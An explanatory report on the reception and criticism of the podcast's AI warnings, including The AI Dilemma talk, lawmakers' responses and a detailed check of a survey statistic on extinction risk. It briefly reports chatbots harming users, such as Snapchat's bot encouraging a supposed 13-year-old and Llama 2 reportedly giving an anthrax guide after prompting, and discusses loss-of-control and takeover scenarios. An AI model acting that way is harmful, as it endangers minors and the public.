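# How the AI Warnings of the Podcast Your Undivided Attention Were Received and Criticised

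## What does the podcast say about AI, and how many people has it reached?

*Your Undivided Attention* is an American podcast about the effects of technology on people and societies. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit co-founded by the podcast's two main hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, produces it. The Center's job advertisement *Producer / Researcher* dates the launch to 2019. In March 2023 the hosts gave a talk on AI, "The AI Dilemma", and released it as an episode. By 2025 another of the Center's job advertisements, *Director of Strategic Communications*, described AI as the organisation's primary focus.

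Before the hosts turned to AI, their subject was social media. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google, according to his website, *Tristan Harris*, and became known for arguing that platforms harm their users by competing for their attention. He reached his largest audience with that argument in 2020 through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary with him as its main subject. The Center for Humane Technology estimates on its biographical page, *Tristan Harris*, that the film reached 100 million people.

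### How the talk came about

Harris says the move to AI began with phone calls in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. People he knew inside AI companies told him that a large jump in capability was coming, that governments were not ready for it, and that the race between the companies was out of control. He has told the story at least twice in 2026, in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026) and, at more length, in an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. *The AI Dilemma*, an undated Center for Humane Technology page about the talk, dates the approach to "the spring of 2023", which must be loose wording, since the hosts were on stage by 9 March.

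Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that he first wondered why the callers needed him, when there seemed to be a thousand people already working on AI safety and governance. He came to believe the problem was that their papers were not turning into policy. He also admitted he had been wrong about the subject. At an effective altruism conference around 2015, he had been annoyed that the attendees worried about a hypothetical AI when he saw social media as a runaway AI that already existed.

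The hosts came to AI mainly to explain other people's worries, although Raskin had some practical experience from co-founding a project that uses AI to decode animal communication. They interviewed people Harris now describes as the top 100 in the field and turned the results into slides. In the talk itself, he spoke of dozens of phone calls and did not name the callers. The account of how the talk came about relies on the hosts' word.

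They showed the slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the web page for the episode. Three dates are easy to confuse:

- 9 March 2023: the recorded talk, at a private gathering in San Francisco, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 24 March 2023: the podcast version, as episode 65.
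- 5 April 2023: the video, on YouTube.

Boing Boing's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) recommended the talk to readers on 31 March, before the upload. The video was meant for a wider audience than the original talk. In its notes to the video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology describes the people in the room as technologists and decision-makers able to influence the future of large language models, but it asks viewers at home to call their political representatives and press for hearings on AI risk.

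### The argument of The AI Dilemma

According to the Singju Post's transcript of the March talk, Harris and Raskin begin with three rules. The first is that whoever invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Their example is the mass-produced camera, which made it necessary to invent a right to privacy. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate, because none of them can stop it alone.

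They then apply the rules to social media, which they call humanity's "first contact" with AI, in the form of recommendation algorithms that pick the next video or post. Engineers set these to maximise engagement, which seemed harmless, but the hosts blame the result for addiction, polarisation, false news and a breakdown of democracy, and conclude that humanity lost. The lesson they draw is mostly about timing, because although many people noticed the harms, by then elections, journalism and childhood had become so entangled with the platforms that regulating them was very hard. With the new generative systems, the "second contact", they argue that there was still time to act before this happened again. Their argument relies heavily on this analogy, and they treat the damage from social media as settled, so a listener who doubts it has less reason to accept what follows.

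To explain why the second contact should be worse, Raskin starts with the transformer, a 2017 design for AI systems that lets engineers treat almost anything as a language, including text, images, sound, brain scans and DNA. He says research fields that had used separate methods and textbooks then merged, so that an advance in one became an advance in all of them.

The hosts then turn to abilities that nobody designed in large language models, which they call "Gollem-class AIs" after the Jewish legend of animated clay. These models learn by predicting missing or upcoming words, and their makers enlarge them by adding parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. Raskin points out that models keep failing at arithmetic as they grow, then succeed at some larger size that no one can predict. In another of his examples, engineers train a model on text in many languages but give it question-answering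 training only in English. Past a certain size, it answers questions in Persian too. He also cites tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. By his account, OpenAI's GPT models had none in 2018 and nearly that of a nine-year-old by November 2022, but researchers noticed only in early 2023. Harris argues that if the makers cannot list what a model can do, they have no basis for presuming it safe.

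Meanwhile, companies were rushing to release these models to the public. Harris says ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with two and a half years for Instagram and four and a half for Facebook. Microsoft was building the technology into the Windows 11 taskbar. Snapchat had added a chatbot to its app, which is popular with teenagers. When Raskin tested the chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old about to go on a romantic trip with someone 18 years older, it was encouraging. Harris adds that people building AI outnumber those working on its safety by 30 to one.

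The hosts expected harms including scams using a voice cloned from three seconds of audio, automated attacks on software, blackmail, and chatbots competing to become the most intimate companion in a user's life. Raskin said that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that whoever had the most computing power for persuasion would win later elections.

The hosts wanted companies to selectively slow the public deployment of large language models and to be responsible for showing that their products are safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft are. Harris said he was not asking anyone to stop research or stop building AI. Raskin added two ideas he credited to people they had consulted, that companies should check who gets access to a new model and that they should be liable for damage if it leaks. The hosts answered the objection that China would pull ahead by arguing that reckless deployment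 weakens the country that does it, and that Chinese developers were following American releases closely anyway.

The talk gives prominence to the largest risk, human extinction, even though the hosts say they are not there to discuss it. Raskin describes the scenario in which a self-improving AI outstrips humans and kills them, calls it a real concern, and says it is not their subject. Harris later repeats that they have not been talking about an "AGI apocalypse" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most mental work). But he had already told the audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI, and he returned to the figure before the end. The figure also comes first in the Center's own list of takeaways from the episode. Listeners could easily have remembered extinction better than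 the risks the hosts meant to discuss.

### How the message changed by 2025 and 2026

Part of the podcast's message about AI changed within two months. In March, Harris was careful to say that the models were not agents with goals of their own. On 11 May, the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), a follow-up episode, warned that anyone could now give GPT-4 a goal and have it make and carry out a plan.

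By the autumn of 2025, the scenario that Raskin had set aside had become central to the podcast's message. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), an episode of listeners' questions, the hosts describe companies racing to build AGI first and reject the idea that profit alone explains the race. Harris describes a loop in which a new model attracts users, the users attract investment, the investment buys engineers and chips, and these, together with users' data, produce the next model. He argues that a company that believes the winner will dominate everyone else will treat lawsuits, lost jobs and even teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots as acceptable damage. By then the hosts were citing real cases in place of Raskin's staged exchange on Snapchat.

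Harris also came to demand more. In 2023 he told his audience that this was not about refusing to build AI. In 2025 he wanted societies to be able to refuse certain kinds of superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that they can be built safely and kept under control, citing cobalt bombs and blinding laser weapons as things people know how to make but have chosen not to. Raskin's emphasis moved in the same direction. In the 2023 talk, AI that improves AI was one worrying trend among several. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, a 2026 interview, he presents it as the point of the race, because whoever automates programming first may get a lead that nobody can close.

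In 2026 the hosts also had a set of proposals, which they had lacked in the first talk, when Harris said, "We don't know what the answers are." The Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* introduces a report with seven principles and with proposals grouped under norms, laws and product design. The hosts argue there for liability laws and against legal personhood for AI, and they ask American listeners to question candidates before the midterm elections. They call the whole effort a "human movement", a loose term that covers both state legislation and turning off phone notifications.

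Tristan Harris has hardly changed how he frames AI. In a November 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he still described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, and in April 2026 he told Sam Harris that the arms race was the only part of the AI story that matters.

### How many people heard it

The best figures for the talk itself are its YouTube views. The Center for Humane Technology reported more than 1.6 million by 11 May 2023, five weeks after the upload. The counter stood at 3,390,320 in April 2024, and the Center gives 3.6 million on its undated page about the talk. Close to half of the views came in the first five weeks. This is a large audience for an hour-long lecture with slides, but a small one compared with the estimate for *The Social Dilemma*.

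These view counts exclude people who only listened to the episode, as well as the audience of *TED Tech*, a separate podcast that carried a 44-minute version on 7 July 2023, according to MyPodcastData. No download figure for episode 65 alone has been found, so the audio audience can't be added to the video audience.

The Center for Humane Technology publishes a download total for the podcast as a whole, but its figures differ. By April 2024 the Center was claiming more than 23 million downloads on its website. At about the same time, Harris and Raskin claimed more than 20 million in the podcast's description on Apple's service. A later version of that description adds a third host, Daniel Barcay, but still has 20 million, so probably nobody had updated the number. The Center also gives more than 23 million in its advertisement for a producer. The total has presumably grown, since the podcast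 has kept publishing, but the highest figure traceable to the Center is more than 23 million.

That number counts downloads of every episode since 2019, including the years when the podcast was about social media, so it doesn't show how many people heard its warnings about AI. The podcast's hosting company, Simplecast, calculates downloads using each device's IP address and software, according to the Center for Humane Technology's directory entry *Your Undivided Attention*. A phone that downloads new episodes automatically adds to the total even if its owner never plays them, and a regular listener adds to it every two weeks.

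The podcast app Castbox listed 146 episodes of Harris, Barcay and Raskin's *Your Undivided Attention* in late 2025. The Center's figure of 23 million downloads therefore averages nearly 160,000 an episode, or somewhat more if one counts only the episodes that existed when the Center gave it. In October 2025 Harris spoke of "millions of listeners". That could be right as a count of everyone who has ever tried an episode, since two million people with a dozen downloads each would account for the total, but it looks too high for the regular audience.

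Other measures are weaker still. Castbox showed 7,523 subscribers and 217,530 plays. Those plays are under 1% of the Center's download total, which reflects how few people use Castbox more than the podcast's popularity. Rephonic's *Your Undivided Attention*, a page of podcast data from about the same time, ranked the show first among technology podcasts on Apple's American chart and 94th among all podcasts there. Chart positions compare a show with its rivals at one moment and don't measure the size of its audience. The video-editing company Choppity has published two conflicting sets of outside estimates, neither of which is reliable. Choppity's *Your Undivided Attention Podcast* gives 110,000 YouTube subscribers and about 580,000 Apple followers, while a second Choppity page with the same title gives 85,000 and 650,000.

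These numbers don't show whether the talk persuaded anyone. A view counts the same whether the viewer came away alarmed, unmoved or irritated, and many of those who chose to watch an hour on the dangers of AI were presumably worried already. The Center says the talk spurred on safety teams inside technology companies, but gives no evidence on the page where it says so. The comments under the video offer a little evidence. One viewer, who had thought people were too worried, wrote "now I get it". A teacher was showing the talk to middle-school classes, where a whole class would count as one view. Another viewer had tried to show it to many people, but they were unwilling to watch for an hour.

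## How did lawmakers and news media respond?

The best-documented case of The AI Dilemma influencing a lawmaker is a tweet containing an error by Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. On 26 March 2023, he told his more than one million followers that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." He said that nobody had programmed it to do this, and that it had "decided to teach itself" and then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. He ended with "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

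The podcast version of the talk was two days old at the time. In The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*, an unnamed source said that Murphy had taken the claim from Harris and Raskin's presentation. An unnamed source is weak evidence, but the wording of the talk supports this account. In The Singju Post's transcript, the hosts say that these models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". Murphy may have heard the episode or seen the slides, which the hosts had been showing in Washington.

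### The quarrel over the tweet

AI researchers objected at once. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the senator that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence was incorrect. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, asked him not to spread misinformation. Twitter later added a context note to the tweet, according to Gizmodo (2023).

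Murphy replied that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech". He said he knew that AI does not learn the way humans do, that he had been using shorthand, and that he was not talking about AI destroying humanity. He argued that handing so many human tasks to AI could be disastrous and that the country was not discussing it properly. He also accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers out of regulating. Mitchell wrote in a blog post days later, *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), that she wished she had been more polite. But she called the accusation "strange and ironic", since she and many other critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that Murphy did.

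Murphy's defence doesn't quite work, because the word "decided" changes who is responsible, which makes it more than a technical mistake. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, pointed out to Gizmodo that ChatGPT answers the public's chemistry questions because OpenAI gave it an interface to do so. Murphy's wording implies that the model, rather than OpenAI, made its knowledge available, which is an awkward implication for a senator who wants to regulate the company.

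Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI policy, thought Murphy was "genuinely concerned" but was harsher about the people behind the message. He told VentureBeat that an organised campaign of fear-mongering was reaching people at the highest levels of power and drawing attention away from harms that automated systems already caused, such as Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers. He said he did not know who was behind the campaign, but he mentioned a "show-and-tell" in Washington and San Francisco and opinion pieces in the New York Times. He probably had the podcast's hosts in mind, since they had presented slide shows in both cities and had just co-written an essay in the Times. He was right that somebody was organising, but he offered no evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

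### What ChatGPT had learned about chemistry

A language model's parameters start out as random numbers. Engineers feed the model a huge amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens. Each time the model predicts the next token, a program adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the parameters capture a great deal about chemistry, because the text includes scientific journals and encyclopaedia articles. Nobody writes the rules of chemistry into the model, so Murphy's "nobody programmed it" is defensible, and Mitchell's "every sentence" went a little too far. But people choose the text and the training goal, and the model never picks a subject to study.

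The hosts share the blame for the error. "Taught themselves" was their phrase, although Murphy dropped their caveat about goals when he added "decided".

Their evidence was also weaker than they made it sound. The Center for Humane Technology's list of sources under the video includes one item on chemistry, a preprint called *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?* In the published version, *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, Jablonka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an older relative of ChatGPT, meaning they trained it further on chemical questions paired with the correct answers. It then predicted things such as the properties of molecules and the yields of reactions about as well as machine-learning tools built for the purpose, and sometimes better, particularly when there were few examples to learn from. In an earlier workshop paper, *Is GPT-3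 All You Need for Machine Learning for Chemistry?* (2022), Jablonka's group did something similar for polymers and two other kinds of material, in some cases giving the model only a chemical's name.

So people had taught GPT-3 these tasks using questions with the correct answers supplied. The hosts are partly excused by the preprint's abstract, which describes the method as "simply prompting" the model with questions and so suggests that it needed no further teaching. But they went well beyond the study in telling the audience that ChatGPT, as the public was using it, did research chemistry better than many specialised systems. They went further still in saying that its makers had just given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from supplies bought at Home Depot. Predicting a reaction's yield is very different from enabling someone to make nerve gas, and nothing else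 in the hosts' source list deals with chemistry.

Murphy was closer to the truth about whether the model could do chemistry than about how it had learned. A later review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, still credits the fine-tuned GPT-3 with matching or surpassing specialised models on various tasks. One of the tests used compounds with no exact match in a Google search, which makes it less likely that the model was repeating something from its training data. Good predictions do not prove that a model understands any chemistry, because it may have found correlations with no chemical meaning. Still, the hosts' underlying point was correct, since a general model trained mostly on internet text had become useful in a field that nobody had designed it for.

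Some critics made the opposite mistake and inferred what the model could do from how it was trained. Bender told Gizmodo that such systems mimic human communication without understanding language, "much less reason". Knowing that a system learned by predicting text doesn't settle whether it can do either; only testing the system can. Her claim has become less plausible since then. By September 2026, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* was describing a year of great leaps in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research.

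### Where Murphy went next

Murphy kept working on AI, and his later arguments don't depend on the chemistry claim. In June 2025 he published an essay accusing the leading companies of a "fraud" on Americans. In a profile for *TIME100 AI 2025*, Perrigo (2025) quotes him as saying that the companies were racing one another to release "job-killing AGI" and that their talk of ethics was "whitewash". Murphy had met executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman. He thought whichever party took the threat to jobs more seriously would gain from it.

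In a speech that Capitol Releases carried, Senator Murphy predicted that AI would bring faster medical advances and cheaper production. He did not oppose the technology itself, but complained that the industry had "fully captured" the Trump administration. After President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, Murphy and Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill to reverse it, with four other Democratic senators as cosponsors, according to Murphy's office. Murphy has also suggested that experts should approve AI products before teachers use them. In an exchange that his office published, he told a witness he didn't think anyone could "overhype" the damage AI had already done to children.

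Murphy's account of companies racing to deploy AI is very close to the hosts'. By 2025, though, many other people were making the same argument, and he had been talking to the companies himself. The episode shows that the talk led a senator to make a striking and partly false statement within days, but it is much weaker evidence that the talk formed his policy.

### Meetings with officials

Harris met President Biden in San Francisco on 20 June 2023. Fortune (2023) lists him among those attending, along with Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who works on discrimination by AI systems. Harris gave his own account of what he told the president in an NPR interview, which Connecticut's public broadcaster carries as *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). He said he had concentrated on truth, trust and democracy, and that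 the group had not gone into specific regulations. He favoured making companies liable for harm their models cause, because that would slow the race to release them. When the interviewer quoted the extinction statistic from the March talk and asked whether he belonged to the worried half of researchers, he didn't say yes or no. He said he did not want to alarm people, but that the stakes were incredibly high and that listeners should call their members of Congress.

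On 13 September 2023 Harris spoke at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, organised by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Most senators attended, and the other guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'* confirms that Harris took part. The hosts' episode about the day, *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, says that Raskin was also an invited speaker. According to the Press Herald, Harris told reporters that he was "hopeful" and that lawmakers had been willing to "tear up the playbook" to keep up with the technology.

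The forum took place behind closed doors, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, so accounts of an exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg come from people in the room, and they conflict. Harris said he had asked engineers to try out Llama 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, and that after some prompting it had given them a detailed guide to making weaponised anthrax. Two senators present said Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris replied that YouTube had no such guides and that Llama 2 gave more detail in any case. One of the senators remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that caught people's attention, though the meeting then moved straight on to the next speaker.

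In another version, Harris lost the exchange. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, summarising a report by Politico, says that Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and that the room burst out laughing. An anonymous official said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". This version is second-hand, and the witnesses behind both versions may have had reasons to make Harris look good or bad.

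Neither version shows whether the instructions would have worked. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Congress that year that even his company's best models could not yet reliably guide someone through making a biological weapon, which makes it unlikely that Llama 2, a weaker model, could. Zuckerberg's answer is also incomplete, because a model that gathers scattered information and answers follow-up questions could help someone who would have given up on a search engine. Testing this would require comparing people using the model with people using only the web, and nobody at the forum seems to have offered such a comparison.

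The Center for Humane Technology also says that The AI Dilemma informed "briefings to governors and their offices". It names no governor and gives no dates, so the Center is the only source for this claim, unlike the claims about the Biden meeting and the Senate forum.

### The AI Doc and the interviews of 2026

Journalists took the hosts seriously from the start, and NBC interviewed them in March 2023. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the Emerson Collective, attended the San Francisco talk and found it "alarmist". He says on the Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic* that he changed his mind after OpenAI released GPT-4 less than a week later, and thought Harris might have been ahead of the curve.

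In 2026 the podcast's hosts, from the Center for Humane Technology, appeared in the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. In the film, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks what kind of world his child will inherit. The hosts said on the podcast that they hoped the documentary would do for AI what *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had done for nuclear weapons.

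Harris made the strongest impression on the critic at RogerEbert.com, whose *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* opens with Harris's remark that friends of his who work on AI risk think "their kids won't see high school". The critic takes this as the fear of people who know far more than the audience does. But the remark is hearsay, and Harris doesn't name the friends, much as the hosts passed on the worries of unnamed callers in 2023. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* contrasts Harris, a prominent critic of AI, with believers such as Altman and Amodei. De Facto Film Reviews oddly places both hosts in the film's optimistic part.

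The complaints are more about the film than the hosts. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gives it four stars out of five but calls it "cloying" and a distillation of "current hysteria", in which everyone is convinced they're right. Improve the News' *The AI Doc*, a digest of opposing opinions, raises the possibility that the film "mistakes sentiment for scrutiny". If that criticism is fair, it applies to Harris's line about his friends' children, which frightens people without giving them anything to check.

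Demand for Harris grew in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. On 19 September, FOX News Radio broadcast its full interview with Harris about the risks in *Extra* (2026). On 8 October, in *The AI Doc* (2026), he argued on the left-wing programme Democracy Now! that the race would change once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighed each competitor's fear of losing to the others. The celebrity news site TMZ also ran an interview, *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies* (2026). Few advocates get a hearing from all three. It probably helps that Harris blames the race on incentives, which supporters of either party can accept without blaming their own side.

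On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and set up a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Since 2025, Harris had been calling for societies to be able to refuse some kinds of superintelligence, but this similarity is not evidence that he was involved in the bill.

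### Public opinion

By then most Americans were worried about AI. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

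The hosts had been spreading this message for three and a half years, but these numbers also had other causes, some much bigger. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views on X, about 30 times as many as the video of The AI Dilemma has had on YouTube, although a view on X can mean only that someone scrolled past. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios also notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before most of them had heard the argument about extinction.

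These polls can't show whether the podcast changed people's minds, because they didn't question the same people before and after they heard it and compare them with similar people who never did. The hosts could also have changed minds indirectly, through reporters they briefed or a senator who repeated their line to a million followers. A survey that asked people only whether they listened to the podcast would miss that influence.

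## Is it true that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

The claim is not quite right. Half of the people who answered one question in a 2022 survey put the chance at 10% or more, and a much larger survey in 2023 produced nearly the same figure. But that 2022 question also covered disasters short of extinction, and only 17% of the researchers invited to the survey replied. The hosts used a real number, but they applied it to far more researchers than the survey covered and left out part of the question.

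### The claim in the talk, on NBC and in the New York Times

Harris told the audience of The AI Dilemma that 50% of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that humans would "go extinct from our inability to control AI". He asked them to picture a plane that half the engineers thought had the same chance of crashing, and said that companies were racing to get humanity on board. In March 2026, the Center for Humane Technology still had nearly the same claim, without qualification, on its page for the episode.

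Lester Holt stated the claim more carefully when he interviewed the hosts for NBC in March 2023. He reported that nearly half of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome "like human extinction". When he asked for Raskin's own view, Raskin said he didn't know and moved on to the plane analogy, to which Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!"

The plane comparison also opens an essay that the hosts wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the New York Times, published on 24 March 2023. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) attributes the figure to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". This is wrong in two ways. More than 700 people answered some part of the survey, but only 162 answered the question behind the figure. The respondents were also authors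 of conference papers, some of them students, and were not chosen for their role at a leading company. The essay does restore a phrase that the talk had left out, adding "(or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" after "human extinction", but the crash in its comparison still kills everyone on board.

### How the survey worked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey between June and August 2022 and described its methods in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The group started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It set aside a random group of these researchers for another team's survey and emailed the others whose addresses it could find, about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 replied, some only in part.

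All participants were supposed to get a broad question about the long run. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Some participants also got one of two versions of a narrower question. The hosts' figure comes from the version about control, which asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asked how likely "future AI advances" of any kind were to cause the same outcome.

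AI Impacts repeated these questions in October 2023 and added a version limited to the next 100 years. It invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people took part, 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both rounds. Each median in the table is the middle answer, so half the respondents answered at or above it.

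| Outcome in the question | 2022 answers | 2022 median | 2022 share giving 10% or more | 2023 answers | 2023 median | 2023 share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment through failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | under 50% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |
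| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The hosts used the question about losing control of AI, which had the most alarming result. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objects that its median was twice that of the general version. The result is also illogical, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it should not get the higher estimate. AI Impacts suggests that this was either chance or a common error of judgement, in which a specific story feels more probable than a vague one. The doubling exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. In 2023 only four percentage points separated the two versions, yet the medians were again 5% and 10%.

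### Did too few people answer?

Sundin also gives the question a "response rate of 4 percent", which is 162 answers divided by 4,271 invitations. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) says that only 3% of those contacted answered "at all". That matches the 149 answers to the general version of the question, which is not the version the hosts were quoting. Most of the researchers who were invited never saw the question, so both percentages wrongly suggest that hundreds saw it and declined to answer.

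When AI Impacts published the results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), it mentioned that it had randomised the questions to keep the survey to a reasonable length. Katja Grace, who leads the project, answers the critics at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that in 2023 at least 90% of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it.

AI Impacts chose at random who received the question, so the recipients are a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, though a smaller sample has more chance error. The standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of answers. For 81 people out of 162, p is 0.5 and the standard error is just under 4 percentage points. The usual margin of error is twice that, about 8 points either way, so if every participant had answered the question, the share would probably have been between 42%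 and 58%. The same calculation gives a margin of about 4 points for the 661 answers in 2023.

Grace's defence is weaker on people who quit partway through. She points out that 95% of participants finished the survey in 2023, but only 73% did in 2022. If the control question came near the end in 2022, as it did in 2023, many of those who quit may not have reached it. If all of them would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more falls from 50% to 36%. If all of them would have answered 10% or more, it rises to 64%.

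The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, like Sundin, calls the hosts' claim false. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she quotes Melanie Mitchell's count of 81 people who gave 10% or more. Mitchell, who had also corrected Senator Murphy's tweet, wrote a separate fact-check of the statistic. Weiss-Blatt argues that 81 people can't represent half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. The count is right, but the size of the field hardly matters. National polls survey about a thousand people to estimate the views of hundreds of millions, and they are accurate if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

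Her complaint about the sample is stronger, because people who published at two machine-learning conferences don't represent AI researchers in general. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts had by then expanded its list to six venues, but she noted that the list still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

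### The researchers who did not reply

About 83% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2022 did not respond, and the margin of 8 points doesn't account for them. The share of everyone invited who would have given extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the nonrespondents would have, to 91%, if all of them would have. The larger 2023 survey doesn't narrow this range, because a slightly smaller fraction of those invited took part.

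Even a moderate response bias could matter. If researchers who saw a risk of 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, a true share of one third would have appeared as one half in the survey. This would require reply rates of about 26% among the worried researchers and 13% among the others, which is plausible.

AI Impacts has several reasons for thinking the bias is small. Its invitations do not mention risk; the one in 2023 gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". The opening page of the 2022 questionnaire was just as neutral. The group also paid participants, $50 each in 2023, so that people without strong feelings would have a reason to reply. Few respondents seem to have been campaigners, since only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the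 median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Sceptics also took part, and in 2022 a quarter of those who answered the broad question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

Most of these checks date from 2023, and they support the 5% median better than they support "half at 10%". AI Impacts also can't make up for missing answers from researchers who think the subject is silly by setting aside the answers of those who care about it most. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that junior researchers, keen to be heard,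 were more likely to reply. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them, like Dietterich, objected to what such surveys might lead to. Twelve people are far too few to show how common such refusals are. Grace thinks it's possible that about 10% of non-respondents refused on those grounds, though the figure is probably lower. If that many did and would all have put the risk below 10%, while the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the hosts' figure of half would fall to about 46%. The true share could be well below half, but 9% isn't credible, because even respondents who had barely considered the subject gave a median of 5%.

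### Extinction, disempowerment and the missing deadline

The hosts' most serious fault was reporting only half of the question. A respondent who expects humans to survive under the permanent rule of machines, or of a few people who control them, could give a high number without expecting extinction. Weiss-Blatt calls "disempowerment of the human species" vague. Grace concedes much of this in the AI Impacts FAQ. She says the surveys can't separate literal extinction from other terrible outcomes, and that there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of the probability on extinction. She also says that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, and the hosts shortened it that way in the talk.

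Weiss-Blatt also objects that the question sets no time limit, so respondents could have had in mind the next decade or the next millennium. AI Impacts has since tested the effect of a time limit. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more to the general question, and adding "within the next 100 years" lowered that to 41%. Most of those who saw a substantial risk were evidently thinking of the next 100 years.

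The respondents' other answers make it harder to cite the survey in support of one side. In 2022, 59% of those asked thought people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, but 69% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Sundin points out that respondents to the broad question gave an extremely good outcome an average probability of 24%, and an extremely bad one 14%.

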